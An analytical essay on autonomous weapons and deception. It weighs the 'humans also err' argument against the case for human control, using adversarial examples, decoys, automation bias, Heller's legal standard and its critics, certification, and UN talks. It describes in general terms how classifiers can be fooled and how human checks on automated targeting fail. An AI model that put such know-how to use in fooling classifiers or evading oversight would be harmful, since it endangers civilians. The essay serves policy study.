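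Armies are already recovering this kind of software. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports on a New York Times investigation of Russian drones that choose their own targets in the last part of the flight. Researchers examined a computing module from the wreckage and found unencrypted data, including pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system would attack. The module was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, so an army could easily buy more for tests.

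A list of target types is less useful to an attacker than a complete working network, and encryption would make either harder to recover. But in RAND's test on small photographs, an attacker who had neither the network's design nor its training pictures did almost as much damage as one with a complete copy.

A deceiver can also rehearse against human observers. The US Army tested dummy tanks on American crews, and since people tend to fail on the same pictures, one army's soldiers are a reasonable stand-in for another's. But such trials are slow because each one needs vehicles, crews and a range. There is also no calculation that can show which change to the paint would most confuse a gunner.

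Commanders are even harder to rehearse against, because nobody can copy one. The deceiver has to learn what the particular commander believes. During the Second World War, Britain took control of German spies in Britain and had them send true information to build trust before they passed on important lies. Britain then decoded German messages to see whether the lies had worked. The operation took years, gave away real secrets, and could have collapsed if Germany had realised that one of the agents was under British control.

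A deception may last longer against people than against a classifier. The German high command kept believing in invented Allied divisions until the end of the Second World War, whereas engineers might retrain a classifier within days of discovering a trick. Until they do, the trick should keep working. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six vision-language models the same path-following pictures three times. Each model's runs mostly failed on the same pictures, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42 to 74 percent of the time. An ordinary classifier with fixed settings has no randomness, so the same picture would fool it every time.

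Human and machine errors also produce different warning signs. A false story aimed at a headquarters can be contradicted by deserters, captured papers or officers who disagree. A classifier that confidently mislabels a truck gives no sign of the error. But if it mislabels every truck on a road, the daily count may drop from 100 to 10, and a competent operator should ask where the trucks have gone. Twenty scattered mistakes among 1,000 observers would be much harder to notice.

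### Near misses and gross errors

An error rate counts an army truck mistaken for a tank the same as a civilian bus mistaken for a missile launcher. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, soldiers wrongly hit 50 army trucks and one bus, while a classifier wrongly hits 20 army trucks and five buses. The soldiers make 51 errors and the classifier makes 25. But if each bus carries 40 civilians, the soldiers' errors put 40 civilians under fire and the classifier's put 200.

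These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to expect stranger errors from classifiers. The philosopher David Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer see a turtle as a rifle. An attacker who can compute a pattern that fools a classifier can also choose which wrong label it gives, and may pick the most harmful one. For example, he could try to make a bus look like a launcher so that his enemy commits a massacre. But the turtle demonstration was done close up, and nobody has shown that the attack would work on a real bus seen from a drone.

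People can make terrible mistakes that don't look absurd. In August 2021 American forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that it was carrying a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They correctly identified a car but misjudged its purpose, and no enemy had tricked them. So how strange a mistake looks is a poor guide to how many people it kills. Classifiers may well make more errors that a person would find ridiculous, but there are no good figures on whether those errors do more harm.

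### How many attacks before somebody notices?

The damage from a repeated mistake depends on how long it continues. Suppose 100 weapons all start attacking the wrong kind of vehicle, each making two attacks an hour. If somebody stops them after three minutes, they will have made about ten wrong attacks. After three hours, they will have made 600.

Scharre's main example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The operators trusted the system and approved the shot. The Army then put its Patriots on standby. About a week later, a false missile track appeared and an operator brought a battery to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired, and the missile hit an American F/A-18. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the invasion destroyed friendly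 aircraft.

Scharre points out that the operators failed to prevent either accident but did stop the system from shooting down one friendly aircraft after another. That seems right, although we can't tell from two accidents how many more there would have been. The Army also had an unusually good chance to notice the errors, because a missing friendly aircraft is hard to overlook. If the Patriots had been destroying decoys, or civilian vehicles behind enemy lines, the Army might have recorded every shot as a success.

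People who make decisions slowly can still take a long time to correct their mistakes. By the usual account, British crews bombed a decoy of the Krupp steelworks for two years. So a fast weapon with good feedback could do less damage than a slow bomber force that never learns where its bombs fell.

The risk is greatest when an army launches many weapons before it sees the first result. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and crashes into them, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. Each Harpy can make only one wrong attack. But if an army launched 100 at once and the enemy had set up false radar signals, by the time the army learned that the first had been fooled, it would be too late to stop the other 99.

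James Dawes, a human rights scholar at Macalester College, makes the broadest version of this argument in *Humanity's Final Arms Race*, published by Common Dreams. He accepts that people misidentify targets too, but compares the difference between human and algorithmic error to that between "mailing a letter and tweeting". He argues that if one targeting algorithm were deployed across a continent, a mistake could make individual human misidentifications seem negligible. He borrows Scharre's image of a runaway gun, which keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, and adds that an algorithm can spread errors even when it works as designed. Its makers may also not know why it failed, and so not know how to fix it.

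Dawes's argument depends on how widely an army uses the same software and how freely it lets that software fire weapons. No army is known to run a whole continent's weapons on one algorithm, and the drones in Ukraine use many different systems. His examples of large-scale errors come from hospitals, photo software and hiring, where nobody was trying to cause them. A central system also lets engineers send a fix everywhere the error has spread, if they can find one.

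Even so, his comparison identifies a difference in how errors spread that the "humans also err" argument leaves out. A person who misjudges a vehicle usually causes one wrong attack. A deceived commander can cause thousands, but his orders still pass through people who may hesitate or report that something is wrong. Identical autonomous weapons can cause that many wrong attacks as fast as one person can fire, without anyone else having to agree.

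## Does "humans also err" answer the case for human control?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early version of the "humans also err" argument in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He thought robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers, partly because engineers can build them without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. He also proposed storing the permanent legal limits in the robot's memory so that nobody could change them without "two-key" permission. These features might prevent killings out of anger or panic, but the robot can still mistake a plywood tank for a real one.

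Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) extended the argument from emotions to perception and reasoning. He wanted to show that soldiers are bad at the judgements that critics want to reserve for them.

### What Heller's evidence covers

Some of the evidence concerns bias. In one experiment, American military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing more often mistook tools for guns. In another, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system judged the same information about an aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received it, and misleading signs did the most harm when they came early.

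Fatigue and fear make human judgment worse. In a Norwegian study, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. When researchers made police officers anxious, the officers made almost twice as many errors in deciding whether to shoot, and shot about one in five surrendering suspects. Training doesn't seem to help much. In a realistic simulation of shipboard air defence, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

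Heller also cites two estimates from real wars. The law professor Gregory McNeal attributed 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification. Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian casualties, put the share in Afghanistan at 50 percent. These are shares of casualties, not of attacks. An army that killed 70 civilians through misidentification and 30 in other ways would have a share of 70 percent whether it had made 1,000 attacks or 100,000. The estimates show that misidentification causes much of the harm to civilians, which is a good reason to want better identification. But they don't measure how often soldiers misidentify targets, so they can't be compared with a classifier's error rate.

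None of this evidence involves an enemy who set out to cause the mistake. The only deliberate deception Heller discusses at any length is perfidy, which means pretending to be someone with protected status, such as a civilian or a surrendering soldier, to attack. He doesn't discuss decoys or adversarial examples. He argues that fighters would have given up perfidy long ago if people could generally see through it, so there is no reason to think machines would do much worse. He adds that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait longer before firing.

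The second point is good. The first shows only that perfidy sometimes works, since a weaker force might keep using a trick that succeeded one time in ten if the alternative was to be shot at sight. Perfidy also tests whether an observer can judge intentions. An observer fooled by a false surrender has correctly seen a man with his hands up, whereas one fooled by a dummy tank has misidentified an object.

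Another of Heller's examples is closer to the problem of decoys. The campaign group Human Rights Watch imagined two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. Heller expects software to be good at telling toy guns from real ones. But he accepts that if the toys look exactly like real guns, and the mother shouts nothing that settles the matter, a person would be better at recognising that the children are playing. Such a toy is in effect an unintended decoy. Its appearance gives no clue, so the observer has to use the situation around it, and Heller concedes that people are better at this.

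He then takes back much of the concession by adding that a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend killed will probably shoot. This is a stronger argument than the claim that everybody makes mistakes, because it explains why people may fail to use an ability that machines lack. But it applies mainly to infantry in close combat. An imagery analyst working a normal shift far from the fighting is much more likely to use that ability.

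### At least as well as a soldier

Heller's standard is that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers would. In 2025 he called this test "strictly relational" and put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He doesn't claim that autonomous weapons are good enough now. He expects some to pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks that passing in dense cities may take decades or never happen. If a weapon did pass and would spare civilians, he thinks the law would require the state to use it.

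This standard is much more demanding than the slogan. To meet it, a state has to compare the weapon with soldiers in the same situation, not just point out that soldiers make mistakes too. In war, that situation includes an enemy who may have studied the weapon. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles they see, and an autonomous weapon attacks 5, so the weapon meets the standard. If the enemy then finds a way to make it attack 50, while soldiers still attack 10, it no longer does, although nobody has changed its software. Heller's standard can therefore take deception into account, even though his evidence does not.

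### What his critics replied

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Heller's article, two replies and his answer to them. In one reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025), who researches international law at the Asser Institute, objects that there is no human baseline to compare the machines with, because we lack statistics on how often people make targeting errors. States also haven't agreed on how many errors they would tolerate, such as whether a weapon is indiscriminate if it is wrong half the time or only if it is wrong 70 percent of the time. An accuracy rate also describes a sample of past data and may not hold in a new place.

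Heller answers that psychologists have found ways to study how soldiers decide, and that extensive figures exist on how well soldiers shoot. But the experiments he cites mostly show how much fear, fatigue or prejudice increases errors in a laboratory or an exercise. They don't give the error rate of a particular unit on a particular front. Bo seems to be right that the benchmark is missing, and under Heller's own rule its absence is mainly a problem for the state that wants to use the weapon. If the state has the burden of proof and nobody knows how well its soldiers perform, it can't show that the weapon performs at least as well.

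Bo also argues that the law requires more than recognising objects. Deciding whether an attack is lawful takes judgement about context, and a classifier's output is not such a judgement. Heller replies that the law mostly relies on things an observer can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands, so that the rules are easy to follow. On this view, telling a pickup from a tank is the same task for a person and a machine.

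He is right about the pickup. But if a rule depends on visible signs, a deceiver can use it to work out what to imitate. The better the imitation, the less an observer can learn from the object itself and the more they have to ask whether it makes sense where it is, as with the inflatable bridges in Yugoslavia that no road led to. Bo's point about context is therefore stronger in cases of deception than in the ordinary cases she and Heller argue about.

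In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Schwarz and the ethicist Renic answer Heller's complaint about the idealised soldier with a similar one, that he compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Heller's own sources give them some support. To show that software can recognise objects about as well as people or better, he had cited two figures of around 95 percent. One came from a company whose system sorts photographs of consumer goods, and the other from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

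They also expect the systems to be brittle, because armies train and test them on limited and sometimes unsuitable data. They quote the researcher Paddy Walker, who warns that hidden or camouflaged objects can confuse a learning system, and that an enemy who tampers with its training data can substantially change its behavior.

Heller accepts the warning about company claims. On data and testing, he repeats that soldiers have the same problem, since no exercise can prepare them for everything. He adds that machines should be easier to train because they don't eat, sleep or visit their families, so they can be trained in many more situations. Their training also doesn't have to include the fear of death, which no exercise can reproduce for soldiers.

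That is a real advantage when the difficulty is noise, heat or fear, but a smaller one when the enemy invents a new trick, because nobody can practise against it in advance. The Go program KataGo had played an enormous number of games before opponents began beating it with a tactic involving rings of stones.

Schwarz and Renic make the more basic objection that soldiers and machines shouldn't be compared side by side, because the comparison treats the soldier as a component with a performance rating and war as an engineering problem. Heller asks in reply what the moral argument against using unpredictable machines would be if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers with ordinary weapons. Anyone who rejects the comparison altogether has to answer that question without appealing to error rates.

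### What a fail-safe has to do

Amoroso and colleagues' argument for human control as a fail-safe doesn't assume that soldiers are free of error. It starts from the finding that small changes to an image can make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. A person would not make that mistake, so a person who has to approve the attack can stop it. The argument could hold even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, because some of the remaining mistakes might be disasters that almost anyone would have caught.

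Evidence that soldiers also make mistakes doesn't refute the case for human control. A human operator has to be right often enough in the cases where the machine is wrong, but doesn't have to be better than the machine on average.

How often that happens depends on the trick. The claim is well supported for a faint computed pattern seen without time pressure, although Amoroso and colleagues' "never" is a little too strong. It is much weaker for a good dummy tank, because its designers usually meant it to fool people too.

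Amoroso and colleagues also recognise that if the law required a person to decide on every attack, software would still advise that person, and an enemy could attack the software. In one study they describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but the module meant to explain the label pointed only to the cloudy sky in the background. An operator who checked the explanation might have rejected the correct label. A wrong label could also come with a sensible-looking explanation. The operator therefore needs to see the original picture, and preferably information the software hasn't processed at all.

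### When two fallible observers beat one

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that people and classifiers are exactly as easy to deceive as each other. The "humans also err" argument would conclude that a human check adds nothing special. That doesn't follow, because a weapon that needs both to agree attacks a decoy only if the same decoy fools both:

$$P(\text{both fooled})=P(\text{machine fooled})\times P(\text{person fooled}\mid\text{machine fooled})$$

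Say that a classifier and an analyst each accept 90 of 100 real launchers and 40 of 100 decoys. What happens when the weapon needs approval from both depends on how far their answers overlap:

| Who decides | Launchers attacked (of 100) | Decoys attacked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 90 | 40 |
| Both must agree, and their errors are independent | 81 | 16 |
| Both must agree, but the analyst approves four in five of the machine's choices without looking | 88 | 35 |
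| Both must agree, and they always give the same answer | 90 | 40 |

In the second row, the pair attacks far fewer decoys, but also nine fewer launchers. Extra caution alone doesn't explain this, because sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.5 to about 1.9. Two equally gullible observers are therefore better at telling launchers from decoys together than either is alone. In the last row, adding the analyst brings no real benefit.

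The gain can be much larger when a trick works only on the machine. Suppose an enemy paints 100 buses with a pattern that makes the software label 90 of them as launchers, and human reviewers accept only two of those 90 labels. Requiring human approval then prevents 88 wrong attacks. Reviewers could be poor judges of decoys in general and still be well worth having. But if they check only what the software flags, they will be better at protecting buses than at finding hidden launchers.

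The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the flaw in the "humans also err" argument. It treats a person and a machine as alternatives, when people who argue for human control usually want both.

Heller's standard has a similar gap. In the table, an autonomous weapon would do as well as a soldier and so would pass, even though a soldier and a classifier together would attack less than half as many decoys. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that reliability depends on the task and the user as well as the device, and that the right comparison is between people using conventional weapons and people using autonomous ones. Bo likewise says that armies mostly plan to combine people and machines, so the useful question is how well a particular combination works. Heller grants much of this but points out that some states will use the weapons to replace soldiers directly,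 as Ukraine has begun to do.

### Time, information and independence

The second row of the table describes an analyst who looks carefully. Bo cites a report by the magazine *+972* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. According to one source, staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that it was a man. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An analyst might have time to reject a bus in 45 seconds, but probably wouldn't have time to find last week's pictures of the same field and look for tracks.

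A checker also needs the right information. In April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone aboard the radar aircraft supporting the fighters had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but that information never reached the controller who was talking to the F-15s. Adding more people to the chain would have helped only if one of them had known about the clearance and been in a position to speak.

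Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Heller reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends without looking for evidence against it. It affects experts and novices, teams and individuals, and warning people to verify the computer's answer doesn't prevent it. It gets worse when operators have several tasks at once and when the machine is usually right. The last finding is a particular problem for defence against deception, because an operator who has watched a classifier succeed for six months will be less inclined to question it when the enemy tries something new.

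People can err in the other direction too. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Heller uses the case as an example of both confirmation bias and trusting a machine too little. The case does count against the view that a human veto is always safe, but the remedy it suggests is a system that gives the crew a prominent warning when their account doesn't match the radar. People and machines are both fallible, which can be a reason to have each check the other.

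Heller draws a different lesson, that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can. That would be good advice if a weapon's reliability were fixed, but an enemy can change it through deception. Software that is excellent one day may be useless the next, after somebody has repainted the trucks, and the commander may not know whether to trust it. A permanent human check helps protect against this uncertainty, but it also means missed targets and lost time every day.

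Heller argues that fast weapons and swarms will eventually leave people no time to supervise each choice, and for incoming missiles that is already true. For this reason, Amoroso and colleagues accept purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. This reasoning is harder to apply to offensive weapons, because an army using them often chooses how fast to work. It could approve fewer targets and give the analysts more than 45 seconds for each.

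### Certifying the weapon in advance

If people can't check each attack properly, perhaps they should do their checking before the battle. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She would replace "meaningful human control", which supporters of a ban usually demand, with meaningful human certification.

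Cummings's certification process would have two layers. A senior official would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers and the armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon can find that target and respect those conditions. For a fixed, well-mapped building, Cummings thinks that a Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard and is much more accurate than a pilot. For targets that move or appear without warning, she would demand proof that the weapon is "significantly better" than people in similar circumstances, which is stricter than Heller's "at least as well". She would also make manufacturers liable for accidents, a liability from which American law protects them.

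Heller endorses certification because it moves the human decision away from the fighting. People who program and test weapons usually have time to think and are not under fire, which removes many, but not all, of the causes of error he lists. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings explains that planners usually select such targets days or weeks in advance. The error came not from panic but from faulty maps and a review that failed to catch it.

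Certification has a more serious weakness against a deceiver, because it takes place before he acts. Suppose a weapon completes 300 trials without attacking a wrong target. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing that (0.99³⁰⁰), so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for objects like the ones in the trials. An enemy will look for something outside the trials that fools the weapon, and the 300 successes are very little evidence of how hard that will be to find.

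Testers can reduce the problem by hiring people to attack the weapon, and by making each certificate expire after a few months or whenever the enemy introduces a new disguise. Cummings asks for strong safeguards against hacking, and she warned that an enemy could exploit the weaknesses of computer vision. In 2019 she also wrote that engineers didn't know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify something. Her low opinion of computer vision is now out of date, since the best models cope far better with odd views and clutter, but their failures are still hard to predict.

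Certification and human control are also compatible. An army could certify a particular classifier, screen and operator together, with a fixed minimum time per target. That would test what Bo and Wood say matters. To learn whether the operator catches the software's mistakes, the testers would need to include decoys that fool the software and count how many the operator rejects.

### Objections that don't depend on error rates

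Many critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if nobody could deceive one. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. Schwarz and Renic similarly write that these machines' lack of any conception of the value of a life matters.

The "humans also err" argument doesn't rebut this position, because a soldier who shoots the wrong man has still understood, or could have understood, what killing a man means. Heller accepts that he can't refute this view and thinks one either shares its premises or doesn't. But he points out that its holders must reject the weapons even if they would save civilians. He also notes that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees its victims, so the objection may apply to much of modern warfare. Evidence that classifiers are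 easy to fool doesn't strengthen these critics' case either, because their objection would be just as strong if classifiers were perfect.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow combines both kinds of argument. He thinks autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves because they fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. Yet he accepts that there would be a strong case for using them if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, whatever the other ethical concerns. On his view, error rates matter a great deal but don't settle the question. Sparrow also argued that a machine that has to respect surrender must be able to tell a real surrender from a feigned one.

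"Humans also err" only partly answers the argument from responsibility. Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is unethical unless somebody can be held responsible for what they do. Heller replies that a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has committed no war crime, so nobody is criminally responsible in that case either. For him, the question is whether machines would produce more of these blameless errors than soldiers do.

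Bo doesn't think we should accept the existing gap as the baseline. She argues that targeting errors often come from a whole system of people, data and software, and that calling each one a mistake lets everybody avoid blame. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, investigators and courts continued to hold the pilot responsible after automated systems had taken over most of the control. An operator with 20 seconds per target could likewise be held legally responsible for a deception he had no means to detect. Human control would then exist only in name, and it would protect the people who designed the arrangement more than the people on the ground.

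### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since the early 2010s, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, banning those whose effects users can't adequately understand and predict, and restricting the rest. Amoroso and colleagues note that deception complicates the second ban, because a weapon that behaves predictably in tests may become unpredictable when an enemy manipulates its inputs. At the convention's review conference that December, governments extended the talks without a clear mandate to negotiate.

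The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments went further on 21 November 2026, when they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The article also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and that Russia has also resisted binding rules.

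If the text does require human control, inspectors will find it hard to verify. They can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a person approved its last attack, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, has suggested that each weapon should automatically record how its operators were involved in every attack and store the record securely. A treaty body could then ask for the record when it had good reason to suspect a violation. If the record included how long the operator looked and what was on the screen, it might also show whether the approval was a real check.
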